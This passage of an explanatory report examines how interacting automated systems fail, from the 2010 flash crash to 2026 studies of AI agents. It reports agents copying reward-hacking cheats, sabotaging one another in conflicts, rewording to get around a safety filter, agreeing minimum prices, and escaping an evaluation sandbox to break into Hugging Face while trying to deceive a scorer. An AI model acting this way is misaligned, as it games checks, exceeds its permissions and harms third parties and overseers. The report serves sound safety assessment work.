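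Some of the first buyers were high-frequency firms, which use programs to trade within fractions of a second and try never to hold large positions. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By selling, they competed with the fund manager for the same few buyers.

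| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The fund manager's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency firms sell too, and the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
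| About 2:51 | The fund manager's program finishes |

The exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price too far. Just before the pause, the remaining orders to buy were worth about 58 million dollars, enough for roughly 1,100 contracts. Buyers returned during the pause. The fund manager's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and sold the other 40,000 as the price rose, so the recovery didn't depend on stopping the program.

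The disruption had also spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading programs had stopped automatically when prices moved sharply, and staff had to check whether the prices were real before restarting them. So few buyers and sellers remained that some orders were filled at placeholder quotes nobody had expected to use, and shares traded for a cent or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because their prices were at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

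### Why volume was a poor guide

The same fund manager had made a sale of this size within the previous year. In that earlier sale, the manager combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, so the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

Trading volume counts every change of hands, so it can overstate how much a market can absorb. In the 14 seconds before the pause, the high-frequency firms traded 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than they started with. A rule to sell 9% of volume would allow another 2,430 contracts to be sold in response to those 27,000.

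A simple model shows how this can speed up selling. Suppose ordinary investors trade B contracts a minute, the program sells S, and other programs resell each of those contracts m times. The program's sales in the next minute are then

0.09 × [B + (1 + m) × S]

This is the same kind of loop as the booksellers' prices with a fixed charge added. If 0.09 × (1 + m) is less than 1, sales settle at

S = 0.09B / [1 − 0.09 × (1 + m)]

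With B at 10,000 contracts a minute, the results are:

| Resales of each contract (m) | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|
| 0 | Settle at 989 |
| 4 | Settle at 1,636 |
| 9 | Settle at 9,000 |
| 11 | Keep growing, eventually by 8% a minute |

The program is the same in every row. If the fund manager had tested it on recorded trading data, the test would have missed the loop, because recorded volume does not react to the program's sales.

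### The dispute over causes

The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected to the emphasis on one seller, pointing out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. The official figures give this some support. High-frequency firms traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, about a third of the total, which implies that about 420,000 were traded. To meet its 9% target, the program would have had to sell about 38,000 contracts in those three minutes, more than it sold in the whole 13 minutes before the pause. Unless the regulators counted volume differently in the two figures, the program fell behind its target, and the loop was weaker than the rule alone would suggest.

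In *The Flash Crash* (*Journal of Finance*, 2017), Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun examined the high-frequency firms using records of individual E-Mini trades on 6 May and the three days before. They found that the firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. They concluded that the firms did not start the crash but made it worse by trading ahead of price changes, as they usually did. An assessor who had studied one of these firms' trading programs on an ordinary day would have seen the same pattern it followed in the crash, but would have had no reason to expect a crash.

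In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the same market. He had used a program for spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel so that others would misjudge supply or demand. The CFTC alleged that he kept nearly $200 million of these sell orders in the market for more than two hours before the crash and contributed to the imbalance behind it. The 2010 report had not mentioned him. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, but the case did not settle what caused the crash.

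These explanations are compatible. Sarao's orders may have discouraged buyers before the fund manager began selling, and the high-frequency firms may have done more damage because so few buyers were left. The crash happened only once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

### When one failure causes more than one other

In a basic model of cascades, each faulty output reaches k other systems, and each of those accepts it with probability p and then produces a faulty output of its own. One failure therefore leads to an expected kp new failures in the first round and (kp)ⁿ in the nth. The expected number shrinks each round if kp is below 1 and grows if kp is above 1.

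| Each output reaches four systems (k = 4) | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| New failures caused by each failure (kp) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Expected new failures in round 10 | 0.1 | 6.2 |
| Expected total after 10 rounds, with the first | 4.6 | 32 |
| Chance that the cascade dies out by itself | 100% | 60% |

A modest change in p therefore determines whether a fault fades or can spread widely. The last row comes from solving q = (1 − p + pq)⁴, where q is the chance that the fault dies out, because each of the four recipients must either reject the fault or start a branch that dies out. With p at 0.3, q is about 0.6. A single trial in which a planted error disappears is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a company would have about a 60% chance of seeing that result even though this network is above the threshold.

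The model assumes that a fault can always reach new systems and that each system accepts or rejects it independently. Real networks eventually run out of new systems, which slows the growth. A model monoculture leaves kp the same but makes the results more extreme, because the recipients tend to accept or reject a fault together.

An assessor can test one system to measure how often it accepts the faulty inputs in the test. That test can't measure k or the acceptance rates of other companies' systems. If all the systems are alike and p is 0.2, the assessor can still calculate that each output must reach fewer than five of them. This condition is useful in an assessment, but somebody has to check it whenever a new system starts reading the output.

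Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, extended the threshold to uneven networks of language-model agents in which a faulty agent can spread its error for several rounds. An error initially grows if

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β is the probability that an agent adopts an error from another agent in one round, and δ is the probability that it recovers. ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly its connections can amplify an error. If every agent's output goes to exactly k others, ρ(A) equals k. In that case, if every faulty agent recovers after one round, δ is 1 and the condition is again kp > 1.

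When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to four arrangements of agents, δ was at most 0.025, so an agent that adopted an error would keep it for at least 40 rounds on average. The adoption probability β ranged from 0.37, where agents communicated in a decentralised mesh, to 0.92, where they worked in layers. So p may depend on the arrangement as well as on the agent, and a figure from testing an agent alone may not apply when it works with others.

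The threshold also doesn't show how far a single error can spread. If messages only move forward along a chain, ρ(A) is zero and errors can't keep multiplying, but one error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

### Errors that pass between language-model agents

A Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "cascading reliability failures" for errors that one agent passes on and the next accepts as valid. It lists three conditions that make such failures more likely: agents send one another free-form text, agents share a model, and the final result is not checked against the original task.

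One of their examples comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A shared file can reach every agent that opens the folder, so k can be large even if no agent sends a message.

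Reid and colleagues take their evidence on how often agents fail together from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,642 records of seven multi-agent systems working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Six experts read about 150 records, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 kinds of failure. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full set. On a test sample, its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time.

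About 32% of the labels fell under "inter-agent misalignment", which Reid and colleagues summarise as roughly one failure in three. In one case, an agent that handled a phone app did not tell its supervisor what format a username needed, the supervisor did not ask, and the logins kept failing. But the largest item in this category, at 13.2%, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Without that item, the share is about 19%. The failure rates are also dated, since most of the records came from models of GPT-4o's generation or weaker.

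The finding about design may last longer. Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall goal to ChatDev, a system of agents that imitates a software company. Its success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points, even though the underlying model stayed the same.

He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, used 1,012 of these records to estimate how often a single handoff goes wrong, and arrived at about 6%, or one in sixteen. If handoffs fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in n handoffs is

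1 − 0.939ⁿ

For 14 handoffs, the median in ChatDev, this gives a 59% chance of at least one failure, close to the 62% of ChatDev records that had a failure of this kind. The estimate relies heavily on one other system, Magentic-One, because the number of handoffs hardly varied in most of the rest. Still, it illustrates how a company could find in testing that each handoff is 94% reliable and end up with a process that fails at least once in most runs.

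Whether the error survives depends on the agents that come after. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured this with three agents in a row. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solved the question with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. The study recorded the answer at every stage. On AGIEval, a set of questions from public exams, the totals across the versions of the pipeline with structured handoffs were:

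| Planner | Wrong answers by the planner | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 213 of 526 | 84 |
| Claude | 106 of 789 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 of 789 | 57 |

The final column also includes any correct answers that a later agent changed to wrong ones. Reid and colleagues conclude that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. That fits the pipelines with Gemini as planner, but not those with GPT-4o as planner, where the number of wrong answers fell by about 60%. Some of that improvement came from stronger models later in the pipeline, which could solve the question themselves.

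This contrast makes it risky to measure p once and reuse it. The best planner made the fewest mistakes, but hardly any of them disappeared, presumably because the questions it got wrong were hard for the other models too. If a company tests its critic on GPT-4o's mistakes and then upgrades the planner to Gemini, the critic will probably catch a much smaller share of errors than it did in the test.

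Errors can shrink as answers pass along a chain of agents. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), agents answered factual questions and revised one another's answers. In chains of three, the score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have removed some true material along with the false.

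Tests of separate agents are much more useful when the connections between the agents are known. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in six kinds of workflow and measured how each agent changed what it received. It then combined these measurements along the known connections to predict how strongly an error would affect the final output. The predictions ranked the cases well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 between predicted and measured effects. A direct estimate that ignored the steps in between had correlations of only 0.36 to 0.58.

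This is encouraging for a company that owns all its agents, because it can draw the map. Yu and colleagues found that about 100 measurements per agent gave fairly stable estimates. But they took those measurements while the agents were running in the workflow, and their method ranked effects better than it predicted their size. A company whose agents deal with another firm's agents would also need that firm's part of the map.

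For now, many companies are less exposed than these experiments might suggest. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose, and that when they did, one agent typically passed the whole request to a single specialist agent. That keeps k at 1, so an error can reach the customer but can't multiply on the way.

### The EU's tests for trading algorithms

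Like the booksellers' pricing programs, the fund manager's selling program would have needed neither a DPIA nor a FRIA. But the EU has separate rules for trading algorithms, and they address interaction more directly than any of the official impact assessment forms. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, an investment firm must test an algorithm before first using or substantially updating it. The tests must ensure, among other things, that the algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading conditions and keeps working effectively when markets are under stress.

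The duty makes one firm responsible for meeting a criterion that concerns the whole market. A firm can run its program in a test environment, but other firms' programs are trade secrets and may change the next day. Trading venues provide test environments, which should include simulations of disorderly conditions. Venues must require members to certify that they have tested their algorithms for this risk and to explain how. The result still depends on how the simulated traders react. The fund manager's program would pass if the simulated traders didn't resell contracts to one another as trading sped up.

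The required stress test has a similar gap. Each year, a firm must check that its systems can cope with twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. At twice the volume, a program with a 9% rule would sell twice as fast, but it would still pass as long as the software kept running, because the test measures capacity.

Tests and limits inside one firm are much better at catching that firm's own mistakes. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found in 2024 that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion, and that an algorithm sold about $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. Share prices in several European countries fell briefly, which better limits at the bank would have prevented.

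A firm can also set limits that apply regardless of what other programs do, as the booksellers could have done with a price cap. For example, it could sell no more than 500 contracts a minute and stop if the price falls by 2%. At that rate, selling 75,000 contracts would take at least two and a half hours, however much other programs resold. The EU regulation requires several such controls, including limits on price and order size and a way to cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders at once.

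However, an automatic stop that protects one firm can hurt the market if many firms use it. On 6 May, some programs switched themselves off when prices moved sharply, as a careful risk manager would want, but each one that stopped left fewer buyers for everybody else. A firm could truthfully certify that its program shuts down safely in a falling market, but that would not show what happens when 50 firms' programs shut down in the same minute. Somebody would have to test them together, as financial authorities try to do in system-wide exercises.

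CME's five-second pause avoided this problem by stopping both buyers and sellers. CME could do that because every E-Mini order passed through its system. It could not pause trading in shares on other exchanges, where the worst prices appeared after the E-Mini pause. US regulators introduced similar pauses for individual shares within weeks of the crash.

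## Experiments on groups of AI agents in 2026

Researchers can run the same AI agents alone and together many times, whereas nobody can rerun the crash of 6 May 2010 with one of the programs removed. Two large sets of such experiments on AI agents appeared in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers groups of the company's Claude models in shared workspaces, markets and meetings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) covers how cheating spreads between coding agents, most of which ran OpenAI models.

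### A search for software flaws

One of Anthropic's experiments shows why companies want groups of agents. In it, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but all had the same instructions and could post on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents in parallel and assigned each a part of the code.

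With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The group also generated more text, 27 million tokens (word fragments) compared with 6.5 million, so it found 9.9 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents found 3.2. But Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, the group found roughly 5 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic regards as comparable to the independent agents' rate.

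Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from the freedom to search anywhere, which independent agents could also have been given. Still, the group's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The group and the independent agents both found only 12 of the same flaws, so the independent agents found 9 that the much larger effort missed. The model also mattered, since a group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

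In that search, one agent's mistake did little damage to another's work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based computer game, whose parts had to fit together. In groups of 80, two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but most were never accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. An assessor who counted only accepted changes would have mistaken this for good teamwork, even though all the games were bad.

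### Price agreements and private facts

In the price experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. If customers buy from the cheapest seller, competition should push the price down almost to cost. Unlike the programs in Calvano and colleagues' market, which could not communicate, some of Anthropic's groups had a private channel, and by the third round those agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Agents without a direct channel still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers.

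The agreement on minimum prices is the clearer result, since competition law forbids such agreements. The matching prices are harder to interpret. Sellers with equal costs also end up at the same price when they compete hard, so the evidence for collusion would be how high the price was, which Anthropic doesn't report.

Another experiment tested whether agents could combine what they knew. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and together these were enough to reverse the verdict. For example, all four might know the same three points in favour of Ann, while each also knows a different point in favour of Ben. Each agent then starts with three points for Ann and one for Ben, although the group as a whole has three for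 Ann and four for Ben.

Anthropic ran 400 of these discussions for each model. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so testing one well-informed agent would have given almost no warning of the groups' failures. Groups of people often fail in the same way, because they mostly discuss what everybody already knows.

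This complicates a DPIA, because dividing information between agents is often a good privacy measure. The retailer might rightly record that its returns agent can't read billing records. But if those records contain the one fact that would clear a customer of suspicion, the privacy measure recreates the conditions of the experiment. The retailer would have to test whether the billing agent shares that fact unprompted, and whether the other agents then revise their conclusions.

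### Agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic also gave three agents tasks that could not all succeed. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language on a shared machine. All three ran the same model, and none knew about the others at first. Each request was ordinary, and an agent working alone could have carried it out without conflict. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model and watched each run for four hours.

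Agents on every model soon treated the others' changes as deliberate interference. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised what they were doing. The models differed mainly in how the conflict ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents removed the harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in.

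The 98% figure makes the agents look somewhat better than they were, because it counts as truces some runs in which one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. In several other runs, the agents agreed to keep whichever version ran best. In one of these, the agent using the Rust language looked for measures that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The losing agents then dropped their users' requests. The program could end up in only one language, so two of the three users were bound to be disappointed, but the agents made the choice for them. A blog commentary, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), argues that somebody outside the group should therefore check whether the result is still what the users wanted.

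Anthropic created this conflict on purpose, so the percentages don't show how often agents come into conflict in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a little evidence on that. The company monitors most internal use of its models. It found one such conflict and called the behaviour very rare. Several agents were solving mathematics problems, and a fault in the set-up sometimes started them in the same folder, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Many stopped one another's programs and tried to avoid being stopped. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was responsible and changed their wording to get around it.

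That case is small but difficult for an assessor. Nobody had planned to run a group of agents, so an accurate description of the system would have covered one agent that solves mathematics problems. The assessor would have had to ask what would happen if somebody started a second copy by mistake.

### How cheating spread between coding agents

Vaid studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. He ran 17 experiments, all preregistered, meaning he fixed the designs and predictions in advance. They involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

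Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of the test cases and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

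Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of every agent's code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. If one problem offers an easier way to cheat than another, teams working on it will have more first cheats and also more later ones, even if nobody copies. Other experiments avoid this by planting the record, so that Vaid decided what each agent saw:

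| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The effect is still large, and a single cheat accounts for most of it. But the 44% in the first row is surprisingly high, since the model cheated only 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. When he gave that sentence to single agents who had no teammates' work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. An assessor could easily overlook such a sentence because it is true and doesn't encourage cheating.

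In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The "accepted" label may act as permission, and the record may supply a method that works where honest code fails. The second would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats. If it is correct, a company that logs blocked attempts where other agents can read them may be spreading the method.

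Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. Vaid suggests that a system should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, so that agents can't tailor their code to them.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating could spread widely from one agent. Each agent saw six neighbours' code from the previous round, without any labels. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

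With six neighbours, the threshold in the simple cascade model is 1/6. The 44% is well above that, and cheating did grow. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In networks where they posted warnings, it reached 12%.

However, copying doesn't explain all of this cheating. Each network had 191 agents besides the planted ones, so the 11% that cheated first were about 21 agents. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the 21 must have cheated for another reason. Vaid found a likely one in a separate experiment, which suggests that seeing honest work fail can be enough to make agents cheat. In that experiment, 14% of agents cheated after they saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty.

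The networks also worked on two problems, and cheating spread on only one of them. On the other, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though the planted agent did. The experiment shows that a cheat can spread through a large network, but gives almost no idea how many tasks this would happen on.

### From one agent's rate to a team's

Suppose a company tests an agent alone, finds that it cheats 7% of the time, and accepts the risk. It then puts 16 copies to work with a shared record. In the first round, the chance that at least one of an agent's 15 teammates cheats is

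1 − 0.93¹⁵ = 0.663

If the system accepts the cheat, and Vaid's rates of 94% and 4% apply, the expected share of agents that cheat in the second round is

0.663 × 0.94 + 0.337 × 0.04 = 0.637

or 64%. In a team of four it is 22%. The agent is the same in all three cases, and the 7% was correct.

This calculation assumes that agents cheat independently in the first round. Copies of one model working on the same problem tend to make the same choice, so the first cheats would be concentrated in fewer teams and the average would be lower. Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a program the same name, which shows how alike such copies can be. The calculation also leaves out the sentence about acceptance, and including it would raise the figure. A company can't calculate a reliable team rate from 7%, but it can see that 7% may be far too low.

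A firm that uses coding agents on its own software will often need neither a DPIA nor a FRIA, because the work involves little personal data and isn't a high-risk use. If it chose to do an assessment anyway, it would be much better placed than bordeebook or an employer with a shared hiring model, because it owns the instructions, the shared record and the labels, and needs no information from anyone else. It would only have to test the agents under the conditions in which they will work.

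### How far the results carry over

Vaid's artificial tasks favoured cheating, because honest work could never pass and he planted the first cheat in most experiments. Every task was a programming problem, and about 80% of the agents ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The results also depended on the details of the setup. In his first experiment, showing single agents a working cheat raised cheating only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and presenting the cheat as a teammate's accepted work made no difference.

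The choice of model mattered even more. When agents running Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, they reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, however, Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they cheated, then showed the small models' code to other models as examples. Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in up to 85% of its submissions and another kind in at most 19%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied the first kind. The two studies tested different Claude versions and different cheats, and a low rate for one model and one cheat is weak evidence that the rate will be low for others.

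Anthropic's experiments used only Claude models, often with identical instructions. The company expects agents in real use to vary more in their behavior, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. It published the results as a research post without the code, and some figures come from single runs, such as the 2.4 million requests that agents sent to a queue, of which the system accepted 117.

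Other studies make it less likely that the general pattern is limited to these designs. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It tested up to five models in four everyday settings, including a clinic's calendar and group food orders, and the teams did worse in all four. When the users were researchers sharing a computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent.

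Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that, across 12 business tasks, groups of agents met their business goals better than single agents but followed their ethical rules less well. One cause was that agents working on a narrow part of a task overlooked rules that applied to the whole task, as happened with the retailer's 500-euro cap.

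These experiments don't establish how often such failures happen in practice. Outside an experiment, the agents that come across a cheat may also be the ones most inclined to look for one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests this was the case in an incident in July 2026.

### Tests an assessor could repeat

Some of these experiments need hundreds of agents, but others would fit into an ordinary assessment before an organisation starts using a system.

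| Question | Smallest useful test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does an agent copy a violation that the system accepted? | One agent and a planted record, with a control group that sees an empty record | Low |
| Can agents combine private facts? | Four agents, one discussion and a decisive fact that only one of them has | Low |
| Do pricing agents agree on minimum prices? | Three agents and a few rounds, with and without a private channel | Low |
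| What do agents do when their tasks conflict? | A few runs on isolated machines, and a person to read the logs | Moderate |
| Does a violation spread through a large network? | Hundreds of agents over several rounds | High |
| How many software flaws can a group find? | Dozens of agents, and experts to check the findings | High |

The first test is probably the best value. It needs no live teammates, because a file stands in for them, and the faulty programming problems come from a public collection called ImpossibleBench. Vaid typically used 84 agents per condition. If none of 84 agents breaks the rule, the true rate is probably below 3.5%, since

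(1 − 0.035)⁸⁴ ≈ 0.05

A company with 200 such agents could still see about seven violations at that rate, each of which might set off others.

The retailer could adapt the test to its complaints agent. It would add an entry to the shared payment log showing that another agent successfully credited 400 euros, then count how often the complaints agent exceeds its own limit of 200 euros. If the payment software blocks larger credits, there is nothing to test. The test is useful for rules that exist only in an agent's instructions, such as a rule to ask for a photograph of the damage.

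Larger tests soon become expensive. Paliskara and colleagues turned three of their settings into a benchmark of 74 scenarios. Running all of them once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. An assessor could afford to run a few scenarios close to the planned use. Once a problem is known, the fix can be simple. In the clinic, three extra instructions, including a rule to book urgent patients for the same day, raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. For group orders, the better remedy was to block the purchase until the agent had read its messages.

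The planted record should come from a real run. In one of Vaid's experiments, 48 of 84 agents copied cheats that other agents had written, but only 11 of 84 copied cheats written by the experimenters. An assessor who wrote the record by hand could therefore get a reassuring result even if the agents would copy cheats from a real run.

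## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents under evaluation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and data. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, cut off from the internet. It didn't foresee the attack, even though it ran every agent, wrote the instructions and kept the records. In the pricing and hiring cases, by contrast, an assessor lacked facts that other firms held.

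*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI's technical report also covers the weeks before and after.

### From a download service to an attack

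The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't lead to the flag. In OpenAI's runs, 198 of the exercises (22%) have never been solved by any model.

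All the agents could download software packages from one shared service, and some discovered that they could also leave messages there.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note in the service, asking for a missing file |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders trace suspicious traffic to ExploitGym agents that use the service as a message board, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
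| 4 to 6 July | The agents' activity overloads the service, and OpenAI rebuilds it without the old messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posts them on the board |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others join in |
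| 12 July | Many of the agents stop at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert about other agent activity leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in |

About 1,200 agents used the new board in its first five days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

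Those that did usually had an impossible task. The 198 unsolved exercises made up 93% of those discussed on the board. Exercise for exercise, an unsolved one was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise, so they had little need of solutions. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way.

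OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so an agent could have submitted its flag and passed. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym, and their instructions stated that they would fail if they used any other approach. A truthful account of the scoring might have prevented the attack, but the agents could then have cheated on every exercise, which would have made the scores worthless.

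The disagreement over the agents' motive matters to an assessor. If the agents broke in to get the answers, the obvious precaution is to secure the answers. That would have done little to stop agents that already had them and were trying to find out how their work would be marked.

### What a group could do that one agent could not

An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot watch the scorer work and then use what it learns. Some agents on the board got around this by setting up small programs before they submitted, which would message the board when the scorer touched their files. This could help other agents but not the one that did it, which could fail its own exercise if it made a mistake. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little working time left that might take such risks.

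One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. When an agent showed on 11 July that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of active agents that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%, much as accepted cheats spread in Vaid's experiments. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

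Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. By 13 July the group had still not found a general way to fool the scorer, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### How firm the findings are

The numbers and the order of events are well supported. The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from the results that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

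The finding on motive is less certain because it rests on what the agents wrote while they worked, and most of the records were too long for a person to read. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These reading agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The team noticed no lies but was not confident it would have caught them. It still seems likely that the attacking agents wanted to understand the scorer, since that fits the fact that they already had the flags.

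OpenAI chose the dates and agreed a list of seven questions with the investigators. It could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how good the safeguards were, or how OpenAI responded. The investigation therefore did not establish why the company failed to foresee the attack, and any explanation has to be inferred, mostly from OpenAI's own account.

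### Why one company did not see it coming

One possible explanation is that OpenAI assumed the agents were isolated and never tested that assumption. This fits the situation in early May fairly well. The agents all used the same login for the download service, and they could leave each other notes without exploiting a security flaw. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the service was not designed to keep its users from communicating.

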